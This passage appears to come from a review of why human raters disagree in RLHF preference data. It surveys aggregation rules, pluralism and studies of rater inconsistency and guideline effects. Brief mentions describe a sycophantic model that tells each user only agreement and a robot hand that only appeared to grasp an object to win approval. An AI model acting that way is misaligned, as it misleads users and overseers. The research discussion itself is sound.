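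Rankings also leave out how much each person cares. Suppose three people would score one response 9, 9 and 1, and another response 6, 6 and 6. The first has a higher average (6.3 to 6) but a lower minimum (1 to 6). Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of rules that runs from the plain average to one based only on the least satisfied person's score. To use any of them, a developer has to assume that one person's 6 means the same as another's, which may be false.

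Averaging scores can also give raters a reason to exaggerate. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, a rater thinks a response deserves a 3 and expects two others to give it a 6. By reporting a 0, this rater lowers the average from 5 to 4, closer to their own 3. Using the median removes the incentive, because it stays at 6 either way. Raters have a reason to exaggerate if they want the model to suit them, but not if they only want to apply the developer's judgement.

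Conitzer and colleagues suggest, among other designs, asking a jury to rank the responses to each prompt and combining the rankings by a stated rule before training the reward model. A jury of ten needs ten times as many ratings per prompt as a single rater would, and the developer still has to decide who should sit on it. Coyne adds that agreement is the wrong test of quality for raters who represent a population, because they should disagree where the population does. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) covers later proofs of when existing methods violate properties that people want from a voting rule.

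### Three senses of pluralism

A developer who wants to respect these differences also has to decide what the model should do about them. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three possibilities. For example, a user might ask whether raising the retirement age is a good idea in a country where 60% of people favour it and 40% oppose it.

- An *Overton pluralistic* model sets out every reasonable answer, so it would give both positions. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political views that the public considers acceptable.
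- A *steerably pluralistic* model answers faithfully from whatever perspective the user or developer specifies, such as that of a trade unionist.
- A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as the population does, so it would say yes in about 60% of conversations and no in about 40%.

These aims can conflict. Matching the population is useful for simulating a survey, but most people asking for advice would not want an answer picked at random. A developer also has to decide which people the model should reflect. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a separate question, since the same model might match a whole population well and a subgroup badly.

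Sorensen and colleagues suspected that alignment training makes models less distributionally pluralistic, meaning that the spread of their answers matches the spread of people's answers less closely. They gave several models multiple-choice questions on public opinion and personality before and after such training, and measured how far the models' answers were from people's, with zero meaning an identical spread. For the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the distance from American opinion rose from 0.37 to 0.53. American and Japanese opinion were only 0.26 apart by the same measure. The distance also rose in almost all the other comparisons.

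This fits the earlier calculation, in which a 60–40 split among raters became 98–2 in the model. But the calculation may be only part of the explanation, because some of the models had been through other kinds of fine-tuning. The newer results from Zhang and colleagues suggest the narrowing persists. In English, the responses of all 21 models they tested leaned almost entirely towards secular and self-expression values, and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

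### The need for a default

The main objection to this view is practical, because a model has to respond even when a new user asks a question and gives no hint of what they want. Training with a pooled reward model at least produces an answer that many people like, and where raters broadly agree, as they did on factual accuracy in PRISM, averaging their preferences loses little. OpenAI accepts that no single set of behaviours is likely to suit everyone, but notes that a model's defaults are powerful.

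One reply is to adapt the model to each user, so that most people soon stop using the default. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a group of diners who split up and go to different restaurants, and they consider building several AI systems for different groups. They also warn that separate systems may divide people unnecessarily or come into conflict with each other, and that a national government may need one system for all its citizens.

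A model that adapts to individual users may also become sycophantic, learning what pleases them and no longer telling them anything unwelcome. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that such a model can be pluralistic across a population while each user hears only agreement, and reports signs of the problem in two leading models. Kirk and colleagues add that people may prefer things that are bad for them or for others. Some of their raters wanted models that act like humans, despite evidence of harm.

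Presenting several answers avoids guessing who the user is. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train even a small model to do this without help from other models. Presenting several answers works best for advice and contested questions, where there is room for a long reply. Sorensen and colleagues warn that it can create false balance if the developer defines the range of reasonable answers badly, and that people's preference for assertive answers may work against it. Listing views is also a default, and it will annoy users who wanted a recommendation.

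The remaining option is to choose the default by an open procedure, so that people whose preferences lose out can at least see how and why. OpenAI has taken a step in this direction by asking more than 1,000 people worldwide about model behaviour and revising its Model Spec in response. This can make a default more legitimate, even if it doesn't suit everyone. The result can also depend on the voting rule, as the example of the 23 raters shows.

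All these replies assume limits that users cannot change. Sorensen and colleagues favour models that people can steer "within an acceptable range", and would let developers rule out, for example, hateful perspectives. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that developers should put a non-negotiable minimum standard ahead of people's preferences, even though this would exclude a vast number of those preferences.

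Where such a floor applies, a rater who prefers a forbidden response has made an error by the developer's standard, even if the preference is sincere. Coyne therefore recommends that developers split the rating task into separate dimensions and decide what role raters should play in each. A developer could then overrule raters on whether a response helps with a crime, but take into account their disagreement about whether it should mention faith to someone in mourning.

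## What a disagreement between raters can mean

A developer who wants to overrule raters on some questions and defer to them on others has to know why they disagreed. Preference data rarely include the reason, and two raters could give the same pair of responses opposite labels for at least five reasons. One rater may have made a careless mistake. The two may have understood the task differently, believed different things about the responses, or wanted different things from the model. One of them may also have had no settled preference and picked a response because the form required one.

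Each cause needs a different remedy, and the wrong remedy can do harm. For example, a majority vote removes most slips but entrenches an error that most raters share, as with the copied summaries.

### Slips and unclear tasks

Survey researchers have long had to separate slips from lasting differences between people, and Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt their methods to labelling. In the simplest version, each label is the sum of four parts:

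label = true label + difficulty of the item + lasting tendency of the rater + slip of the moment

In one example, two raters judge the same claims twice. Both times, the first rater accepts that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures, and the second rejects it. This lasting difference comes from the first rater's medical knowledge. On the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, the second rater answers "true" once and "false" once, and the "false" answer is a slip. If each rater had judged each claim only once, the two disagreements could have looked the same.

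Asking more people, or letting the same people look again, can correct slips. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), raters went over answers a second time. On one set of questions, most of which had a clear answer, a measure of agreement similar to kappa rose from 0.69 to 0.73, and the share of items with a strict majority rose from 92.4% to 96.6%. Some of the second-round raters were revising another person's answer and may have just accepted it, so correcting slips probably explains only part of this small gain.

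Having raters look again does not help when the task itself is unclear. In one dataset, a user tells the model to pretend to be a server for PostgreSQL, a database program. In one response the model introduces itself as a robust and scalable server, and in the other it prints a command prompt and waits for input. Both are reasonable readings of the request, and a rater who has settled on one will probably make the same choice next time.

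Guidelines can be unclear in the same way. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each rater can apply their own reading consistently, so repeating the question will not expose the misunderstanding. The developer has to ask raters how they understood the word, or check whether some groups use it differently, and then say which reading it wants. When the user's request is unclear, the developer can instead have the model ask what the user meant.

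### Different beliefs about the same response

Two raters can understand the task in the same way, want the same things and still choose opposite responses, because one of them has noticed something that the other missed. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give a formula for this. They assume that people judge behaviour by its features, such as correctness or brevity, and attach a reward to each. A rating then depends on how strongly the rater believes each feature to be present:

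score = sum over features of (believed strength of the feature × reward for the feature)

The true value of a response has the same form, with actual strengths in place of believed ones.

Suppose two raters both give correctness a reward of 10 and brevity a reward of 1. Response 1 is correct but long, and response 2 is wrong but short. One rater sees the error in response 2 and the other does not.

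| Response | Rater who sees the error | Rater who misses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct, long) | 10 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 10 | 10 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 10 |
| 2 (wrong, short) | 10 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 | 10 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 11 |

The two raters have the same reward function but usually choose different responses. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the first rater picks response 1 almost every time and the second picks it 27% of the time. Pooling their choices equally gives response 1 a 63% win rate, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.55 points, although both raters would put the gap at 9 if they knew the facts. If more than about 68% of raters miss the error, the reward model learns to score the wrong response higher.

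A developer who takes the second rater's scores at face value will also misjudge what this rater wants. The rater gave 10 to a correct, long response and 11 to a wrong, short one, so it looks as if they value correctness at 10 and brevity at 11. A developer who knows that the rater believed both responses were correct can work out that they value correctness at 10 and brevity at only 1. Response 2 is short but wrong, so it deserves a score of 1, and the developer can work this out without a rater who saw the error.

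Lang and Forré propose treating a rating as a judgment of what the rater believed the system had done. When the robot hand only appeared to grasp an object, a developer who knew that the raters believed the grasp was real could take their approval as evidence that they wanted the hand to grasp the object.

The method works only if raters' beliefs vary enough. Lang and Forré prove that ratings determine the true values when a person's beliefs, taken together, cover every possible combination of features. If a rater instead assumes that every response is correct, correctness adds 10 points to both sides of each comparison and cancels out, so we can't learn from this rater's choices how much correctness matters to them.

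The larger difficulty is finding out what raters believe. Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody has a list of the features a given person attends to. They suggest using the internal representations of a large AI model as a stand-in, but their paper is theoretical and they present the idea as preliminary.

For most rating jobs, it is simpler to give raters what they are missing, such as sources, time to check claims or colleagues with the relevant expertise. This also helps show why raters disagree. If a rater switches to response 1 after learning about the error, the disagreement was about facts. If the rater still prefers response 2, the two raters disagree for another reason.

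### Different values

One prompt in the MultiPref dataset is a request for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response says physical discipline is not acceptable, and the other lists methods. Some raters might reject the second response because they think such methods injure animals or don't work, and evidence could change their minds. Others might reject it because they think hitting an animal is wrong whatever the effect. Still others might prefer it because they think an assistant should answer the question and leave the decision to the owner.

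Clearer wording and more facts will not make these last two groups agree. The developer has to choose one default for everyone or let the model respond differently to different users.

Raters often differ in both their beliefs and their values, which makes the two hard to separate in a single rating. Under Coyne's proposal to split the rating task, a developer could ask one question about whether the listed methods cause injury and another about whether the model should have answered, and then handle disagreement on each separately.

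### What divided raters in two datasets

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied which pairs of responses divide raters and why. (They are a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who surveyed people in five countries.) Developers usually combine several people's ratings into one label before they publish a dataset. This team obtained the individual ratings behind two such datasets:

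- *MultiPref* has about 10,000 pairs, and four raters judged each one. They picked a response or called a tie, and said whether the better response was significantly or only slightly better.
- *HelpSteer2* has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. Raters scored each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a difference of one point as a slight preference and a difference of two or more as a significant one.

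A pair of responses counted as diverging if raters disagreed about which was better and at least one rater had a significant preference. About 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The first public release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, so anyone who used it would have seen less disagreement than there was.

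To find the causes, the researchers developed a list of categories from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of them then independently classified 50 new pairs from each. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a pair could have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
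| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because the model says it is unable | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than mistakes. They estimate that more than 75% of disagreements involve matters such as length, technical level or how to interpret an unclear prompt.

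The classification is weaker evidence for this conclusion than the percentages make it seem. The researchers inferred causes from the responses without asking the raters, and almost any two responses differ in length or format. If a tired rater clicked the wrong button on a pair with one long and one short response, the researchers could easily have classified the disagreement under "length". The last category combines differences in beliefs and values, since some raters may have missed an error while others noticed it and thought it unimportant. The three researchers also agreed only moderately on the classifications, with a kappa of just under 0.6.

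The number of diverging pairs also does not show whether slips alone caused the disagreement. Four raters with identical reward functions who each slip on 12% of pairs would split on 40% of them. This comparison is rough, because the raters could also call ties and the researchers left out pairs where nobody felt strongly. Raters sometimes significantly preferred opposite responses, which is better evidence that more than slips was involved. They did so on 74 of the 500 MultiPref pairs that the researchers kept for testing, and on 69 of 576 in HelpSteer2. Two careful readers with the same priorities should seldom disagree this strongly unless one knows something the other does not.

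The researchers next trained reward models on each dataset, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. One version learned from the majority label for each pair, and another from every individual rating. The table shows the Bradley–Terry probability that each reward model gave to the response it scored higher.

| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all ratings | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all ratings |
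|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rater rejected the majority's choice | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Most raters called a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Raters diverged | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Significant preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

On MultiPref, the reward models were about as decisive when raters disagreed as when they agreed. On HelpSteer2, they were only slightly less decisive when raters disagreed. Training on every rating made the models less decisive overall, but they still failed to distinguish the pairs of responses that raters disagreed on from the rest.

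Both the formula and the networks' learning are at fault. The formula can represent a three-to-one split among raters as a 75% chance that a rater picks A, but the network has to recognise from the text that the pair is likely to divide people, and these networks did not. Suppose a developer had one pair that strongly divided raters and one that did not, and guessed that the pair with the smaller score gap was the divided one. The guess would have been right 46% of the time on MultiPref and 48% on HelpSteer2, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Two larger reward models from other developers also scored below 50%. The one with 27 billion parameters scored 49%, and the one with 70 billion scored 40%.

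A model grader also declared a winner about as often when raters disagreed as when they agreed. On MultiPref, it did so in 74% of diverging pairs and 73% of pairs on which raters agreed. When raters were divided over whether the model should have complied with a request or refused it, the grader picked the response that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Replacing the raters with this grader would therefore have hidden their disagreement and favoured compliance over refusal.

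### Ratings that report no settled preference

Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that a rating is always evidence about what somebody wants, an assumption that applies whether raters share a reward function or have separate ones. They start from public opinion research. In a study published in 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times often had little relation to each other. Many of them apparently had no opinion on the issue and answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Psychologists later found that people often work out a preference only when someone asks for it, using whatever comes to mind. For example, people may choose A over B and then give B the higher score. They also react differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate, though the two are equivalent.

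Raters may give such answers because they are paid to answer, often can't say that they have no preference, and judge new text on questions they may never have considered. Ghafouri and colleagues think raters usually do have a real preference when responses clearly differ in quality. They think the problem arises with political neutrality, emotional support, harm and controversial advice, which are the topics on which developers most want to know what people value.

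If raters don't always have a settled view, more data and better statistics will not be enough. Averaging cancels out random errors around a settled view, but it can't recover a view that doesn't exist, and it wouldn't remove any effect of the question's wording or layout. Giving each rater a separate reward model would be no better, because the model would fit tastes that the rater doesn't have.

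Some people in the PRISM dataset scored the same response to the same prompt more than once, on a scale of 1 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same person's scores differed by at least 15 points, and classified them by what seemed to have gone wrong.

- In 25 cases they saw no basis for a preference at all. One person had scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
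- In 14 cases the person seemed to have formed a view on the spot. Someone scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model as 87 and later as 54, perhaps because it looked balanced the first time and evasive the second.
- In four cases the rater seemed to have misread the response or misunderstood the task. One response merely repeated the prompt, and a rater gave it 47 on one occasion and 1 on the other.
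- In the last case the person seemed to have a real but unsettled view about whether a model should agree with a political statement.

They recommend treating each kind of rating differently. A developer should drop or give less weight to answers with no preference behind them, ask better questions when raters form their views on the spot, and fix the task when raters misunderstand it. Only real preferences should go into a debate about how to combine different people's values.

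These 44 cases show that the problem exists, but not how common it is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The scores may be less arbitrary than they look. PRISM raters normally scored an opening reply beside several others, and the same greeting could deserve 100 next to three poor replies and 50 next to three equally good ones. A rater who scored this way would have a settled preference and be using the scale to compare replies.

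In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. Some prompts were nearly the same request in different words, and the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 comparisons between such prompts. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power through its boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. A rater with settled values could have given the 0 by missing the technical meaning of the second prompt, but the label would be just as misleading as one that came from unsettled values.

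The inconsistent raters also judged prompts 13 points less harmful on average. Removing them changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the result as well as adding noise. Another explanation is that people who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent. In that case, removing inconsistent raters would select for strictness. The researchers say nobody knows yet whether such filtering improves a reward model.

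*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether raters know what they have chosen. Fifty people compared pairs of responses and explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had picked. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One participant had chosen a sensible answer about why people call Lucifer the morning star. When shown the other response, which described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

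This is strong evidence against relying on raters' explanations to discover why they disagree. It is less informative about the choices themselves. People may judge two texts sensibly and forget a minute later which one they picked, especially when the page firmly labels the other one as their choice. Some of Wu's participants who had not reported the swap still gave reasons that matched their original choice, so they had retained something of their original judgement.

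### Asking the same rater twice

A more direct test is to have people judge the same pair of responses again without showing them their first choice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this with ten people, who judged responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. When they judged the pairs again three days later, they chose the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% when they had first called a response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. They knew what they had wanted to find out and were judging for themselves, so unfamiliar questions cannot explain the changed choices.

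Someone who thinks that ratings are stable enough has a good reply. The Bradley–Terry formula does not expect a person to give the same answer every time. If a rater with fixed scores picks A with probability p, two independent judgements match with this probability:

probability of a match = p² + (1 − p)²

A match rate of 59% corresponds to p = 0.71 and a score gap of about 0.9 points, and a rate of 74% to p = 0.85 and a gap of about 1.7. On this reading, the ten people had stable scores in mind, and "much better" meant a gap roughly twice as large as "slightly better" did. The sample is far too small to confirm these numbers, but the pattern is what the standard model predicts.

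A weak label is worth keeping if it reflects a small difference between the responses, but it adds nothing if the rater had no preference. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* left the slight preferences out of its training and test data because people rarely repeated them, while Stiennon and colleagues got better results when they kept low-confidence labels.

In a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), 404 people chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They took part in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session contained 60 choices, including six scenarios that came up twice in every session. On average, 6% to 20% of a person's answers to a repeated scenario differed from their usual answer. By the formula above, these figures correspond to match rates of about 89% and 68%.

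Keswani and colleagues estimated how hard each scenario was for a person from that person's other choices, using the same kind of formula as a reward model. People's answers were less stable in harder scenarios, where the estimated gap between the patients was smaller. This again supports the view that people have settled priorities and are uncertain about close cases.

But some of the change seemed to go beyond wavering. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, and a person's models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. If people had only wavered around fixed scores, the time between sessions would have made no difference. Some people seemed to have started considering fewer facts about each patient, while others changed in no clear direction. The figures probably understate how unstable ordinary raters are, because of the 1,410 people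 who started the study, the analysis included only those who passed every attention check and returned at least twice.

Keswani and colleagues point out that the right response depends on why someone's answers changed. A developer has reason to use the later answers if the person has thought further about who deserves a kidney, but the earlier ones are better if the person was tired or had started to rush. The developer can't tell from the choices alone which of these happened.

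Other evidence suggests that raters are more stable when the question is more factual. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people used a five-point scale to rate how similar two responses were, and later rated some of the pairs again with the order reversed. Depending on the kind of similarity, they gave the same score in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, and the average change was a third of a point or less. Because they rated similarity rather than preference, the result doesn't transfer directly to preference data.

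Differences between people can also persist across items. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) examines a dataset in which four people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One chose "neither" more often than the rest, and another chose "contradicts" most often. Such habits would be unlikely if disagreement came only from slips, but they may reflect how much evidence a person demands before choosing a label rather than that person's values. Chew and colleagues applied their framework to the same dataset and found evidence of difficult items, lasting differences between raters and momentary slips.

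A developer needs to compare how often raters agree with themselves and how often they agree with each other on the same pairs. If all raters shared one reward function and wavered equally, the two rates would be the same. If raters agree with each other less often than with themselves, the size of the gap indicates how much they differ in lasting ways, whether in their values, their beliefs or how they read the task. Ghafouri and colleagues note that widely used preference datasets rarely include two ratings of the same output by the same person, so most developers cannot make this comparison with existing data.

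Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater who picks A in 75% of situations has a weak preference and that training on it can be reasonable. They object when the rater's choice changes because of things a reward model should ignore, such as the order of the responses or a rewording that keeps the same meaning. A developer can test for this by varying the order and wording in a small sample, which takes much less work than repeating the whole dataset.

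### When both responses are acceptable

Raters sometimes choose opposite responses even though each would have been content with either, and an ordinary comparison does not record this. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore let people accept as many responses as they liked. In their example, a rater judging answers to when Malaysia became independent could reasonably accept both 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and 1963, when the wider federation of Malaysia was formed.

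Twenty Malaysian participants judged responses to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. For each prompt, three participants judged the same three responses from different language models, marking each one acceptable or not and giving a short reason. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to at least two of the three judges. Keeping only the most widely accepted response to each of these prompts would have discarded at least one other that most judges accepted.

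The 79% figure is weak evidence that people agreed on these discarded responses, which Chua and colleagues call a hidden consensus. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had approved that many at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. When all three judges had to approve, 21.5% of prompts had more than one acceptable response, compared with about 18% by chance.

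In 225 of 321 cases (70%), a single judge accepted more than one of the three responses, a result that does not depend on whether the judges agreed with each other. If the researchers had demanded one winner, these judges would have had to give a ranking that might have meant very little to them, and any difference between their rankings would have looked like a conflict. Their written reasons suggest that many had thought about what they accepted. On a question about using Malay in a private company, all three judges accepted practical advice about office life. Two of them also accepted a reply about the tension between national identity and business custom, because it explained both sides.

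The sample was small, and the researchers chose prompts on which they expected Malaysians to differ, so the 70% figure may not apply to ordinary requests. But a developer can easily copy the method by asking raters whether each response is acceptable before asking which is better. If two raters accept both responses but rank them differently, the developer can treat the pair as a near tie. If each rejects the response that the other prefers, the developer still has to find out whether they disagree about the task, the facts or values.

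## What training and written guidelines do to disagreement among human raters

Written instructions can settle disagreements about how to read the task. They do less for a rater who cannot recognize a factual error, because a rule against errors does not help the rater find them. When raters want different things from the model, a developer writing guidelines can only ask them to set their own preferences aside.

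Developers often sum up the effect of all this in one agreement figure, which can rise because raters change their judgement or because the developer dismisses those who disagree. Suppose ten raters compare short and long responses that are otherwise equally good. Seven always choose the short one and three always choose the long one, so two raters drawn at random agree 53% of the time. If training persuades the three to follow a rule in favour of short responses, agreement rises to 100%. It also rises to 100% if the developer dismisses them, though nobody's judgement has changed.

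### From a written rule to a rater's choice

Guidelines usually start by naming the attributes that count. The NVIDIA researchers who built the HelpSteer2 dataset published their guidelines in full. Raters scored each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024, *HelpSteer2*). The guidelines define each score: on correctness, for example, a 4 means the response is completely accurate and leaves out nothing necessary, and a 2 means it mixes correct and incorrect information. These definitions give two raters who notice the same invented detail a reason to give the same score.

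Raters also ticked boxes for particular faults, such as missing key information, and rated how confident they were about correctness. They were supposed to choose "not confident" if they could not verify an important claim. The confidence rating helps with differences in belief because it lets a developer distinguish a rater who checked a response from one who guessed.

Raters can't use a list of attributes alone to choose between two responses that each do well on a different attribute, so developers also have to rank the attributes. InstructGPT's raters had an explicit order of priority. HelpSteer2's scale leaves more of the weighing to raters, who give the top helpfulness score to a response that fully matches the spirit of the request.

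Worked examples help raters when a rule's wording doesn't make clear which cases it covers. HelpSteer2's raters had to skip questions about the assistant's own identity or licence. In the guidelines' examples, "who made ChatGPT" is acceptable because it concerns an outside model, but a question about the licence on "your outputs" is not.

Training adds practice to the written guidelines. A rater judges an item, sees the developer's answer (the gold label) and the reason for it, and then tries another. Practice can expose a misreading that the rater would not have noticed alone, and it can convey priorities that the guidelines don't state. For the earlier dataset *HelpSteer* (2023), raters took an introductory course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses, and HelpSteer2 took most of its screening procedure from that project. Such a test teaches raters, but it also selects them if the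 developer turns away those who fail, as happened with InstructGPT's screening tests.

Developers could learn more from disagreements if raters recorded which rule they applied. According to *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), raters usually don't, so labels can't be traced back to rules. Two raters who disagree may have read one rule differently or applied two different rules. A developer would reword a misread rule, but would have to rank two rules that conflict.

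### Three sets of instructions for the same posts

The clearest evidence that guidelines change people's judgement comes from research on hate speech. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), distinguishes descriptive instructions, which invite raters to give their own views, from prescriptive instructions, which require them to apply one view. Someone studying opinions about hate speech needs the first kind, while a social media company that wants raters to apply its content policy needs the second. Röttger and colleagues argue that anyone collecting labels should choose between the two, because a dataset collected without that choice represents neither raters' opinions nor the policy well.

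To compare the two, they recruited 60 people in the United Kingdom through Amazon's crowdworking platform and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a one-sentence definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
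| Apply detailed guidelines and disregard your own feelings | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Because people were assigned instructions at random, differences in who was in each group are unlikely to explain a gap this large. The detailed guidelines changed how people labelled the posts.

By contrast, raters given the one-sentence definition, which said that hate speech is abusive and targets a protected group or its members, disagreed as much as raters giving their personal opinions. The posts that divided each group did not differ systematically either. Röttger and colleagues infer that raters with little instruction fall back on their own views. A developer who only tells raters to pick the more "helpful" response should probably expect the same.

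The experiment is an imperfect guide to RLHF. Only the group with detailed guidelines was also told to judge objectively and disregard their feelings, so that instruction may explain part of the gain. The researchers also chose posts on which three earlier raters had split two to one. This left more disagreement to remove than in an ordinary sample, so the gain would probably be smaller elsewhere. And it is easier to write rules for a yes-or-no question about one concept than for a choice between a thorough response and a brief one.

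The experiment measured only whether raters agreed with each other. In the earlier labelling, the majority had called exactly half of the 200 posts hateful. The kappa of 0.78 implies that raters with the detailed guidelines gave one of the two answers about 83% of the time, so they departed from the earlier majority in roughly a third or more of their judgements. The earlier majority may well have been wrong, but the high kappa does not show which labels were correct.

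Raters can also reach high agreement on language model responses when they have a specific rule to apply. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests models against nine design requirements, six people working in pairs judged whether responses violated a requirement, using that requirement's rubric. They agreed on 86.7% of 180 items, with a kappa of 0.73. They agreed 90% of the time on whether a response was too flattering, which sounds like a matter of taste, but only 20 items tested this. No group worked without the rubric, so how much it contributed to the agreement is unknown.

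Some disagreement remains even with good guidelines. Röttger and colleagues point out that nobody can write a rule for every case, so raters have to use their own judgement in the rest. They add that biases can persist even where the guidance is explicit, citing an earlier study in which a targeted prompt reduced racial bias in hate speech labels without eliminating it. They argue that disagreement under prescriptive instructions needs to be addressed, because either a rater has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate.

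### Teaching people a rule they only partly accept

Raters who follow guidelines may have come to agree with them, or they may just be doing what they were asked. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people's choices fit the formula that a learning algorithm assumes, without changing what those people valued.

Participants first learned a game in which a vehicle moves around a grid. Each move loses one point, each coin earns one point, and reaching the destination earns 50. Participants then compared pairs of short paths. People can reasonably judge a path by its score so far or by the highest final score still possible from where it ends.

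Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from the destination. One path goes three moves in the wrong direction and picks up a coin. Its score so far is −2, and since the destination is now eight moves away, its best possible final score is 40. Another path goes three moves towards the destination without picking up a coin. Its score so far is −3, but its best possible final score is 45. The coin path is therefore better when judged by score so far but worse when judged by best possible final score, although both standards use the same point values.

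The researchers tried three ways of steering people towards one of these rules. They displayed the relevant number beside each path, trained people to calculate and use it, or only changed the question. Training included a worked example, warnings about how not to choose, and two sets of six practice pairs with feedback. Participants then judged 50 new pairs without feedback. In a further experiment, people trained on the delivery game judged paths in a space game with different point values. The table shows the share of choices that fitted the rule.

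| Intervention | Rule | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | Score so far | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Displaying the number | Best possible final score | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Score so far | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Best possible final score | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training in one game, judging another | Score so far | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training in one game, judging another | Best possible final score | 72.9% | 72.6% |
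| Changing the question | Score so far | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Changing the question | Best possible final score | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Training had its largest effects on the rule that people were less inclined to follow without it. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants how often they had agreed with the rule, on a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"). The average was 6.3 among those trained to use the best possible final score, but only 4.2 among those trained to use the score so far. In the space game, people followed the score so far in 86% of choices but rated their agreement with it at 4.8. They were applying somebody else's standard, as raters would under the shared-function view. The scores that explain a rater's choices at work may therefore be weak evidence of what that person would want from a model.

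These experiments are small. Each group that saw the numbers displayed had about 40 people, but the other groups had only nine or ten each. The significance tests for training use about 500 choices per group, made by just ten people. The trained groups also answered a question that named their rule, so the effect of training includes an effect of wording. Everyone had learned the same point values, whereas people who rate language models often disagree about what deserves points.

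A rater who passes a test at the end of training may still drift from the guidelines on real work, so developers who rely on gold labels have reason to keep mixing them into later batches. In the group trained to judge by the score so far, everyone did equally well on the last six practice pairs, yet about a quarter of the group's later choices broke the rule. In the group trained on the other rule, practice scores did not predict who would follow it later, although ten people are too few to detect anything but a strong link.

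Training on the best possible final score had no effect in the space game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning a demanding rule and then a second game tired participants out. These participants rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 out of 7, compared with 1.2 among those who learned the simpler rule. The researchers also note that untrained people already followed the rule in most choices, which left less room for improvement.

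Training raters to follow a rule more closely can make the learned reward worse. When people trained to choose by the score so far judged paths in the original game, the reward functions learned from their choices led to good play less often than those learned from untrained people's choices. The researchers attribute this to the rule itself, because choices based only on the score so far can leave the underlying rewards unclear.

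### Trained staff and the general public

A developer could also compare trained raters with untrained ones. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, had two groups judge 209 pairs of responses on subjects such as general knowledge, logic and mathematics. One group was highly educated staff who had been through several rounds of specialized training, and the other was people hired from the general public. For each pair, raters chose the better response or called a tie.

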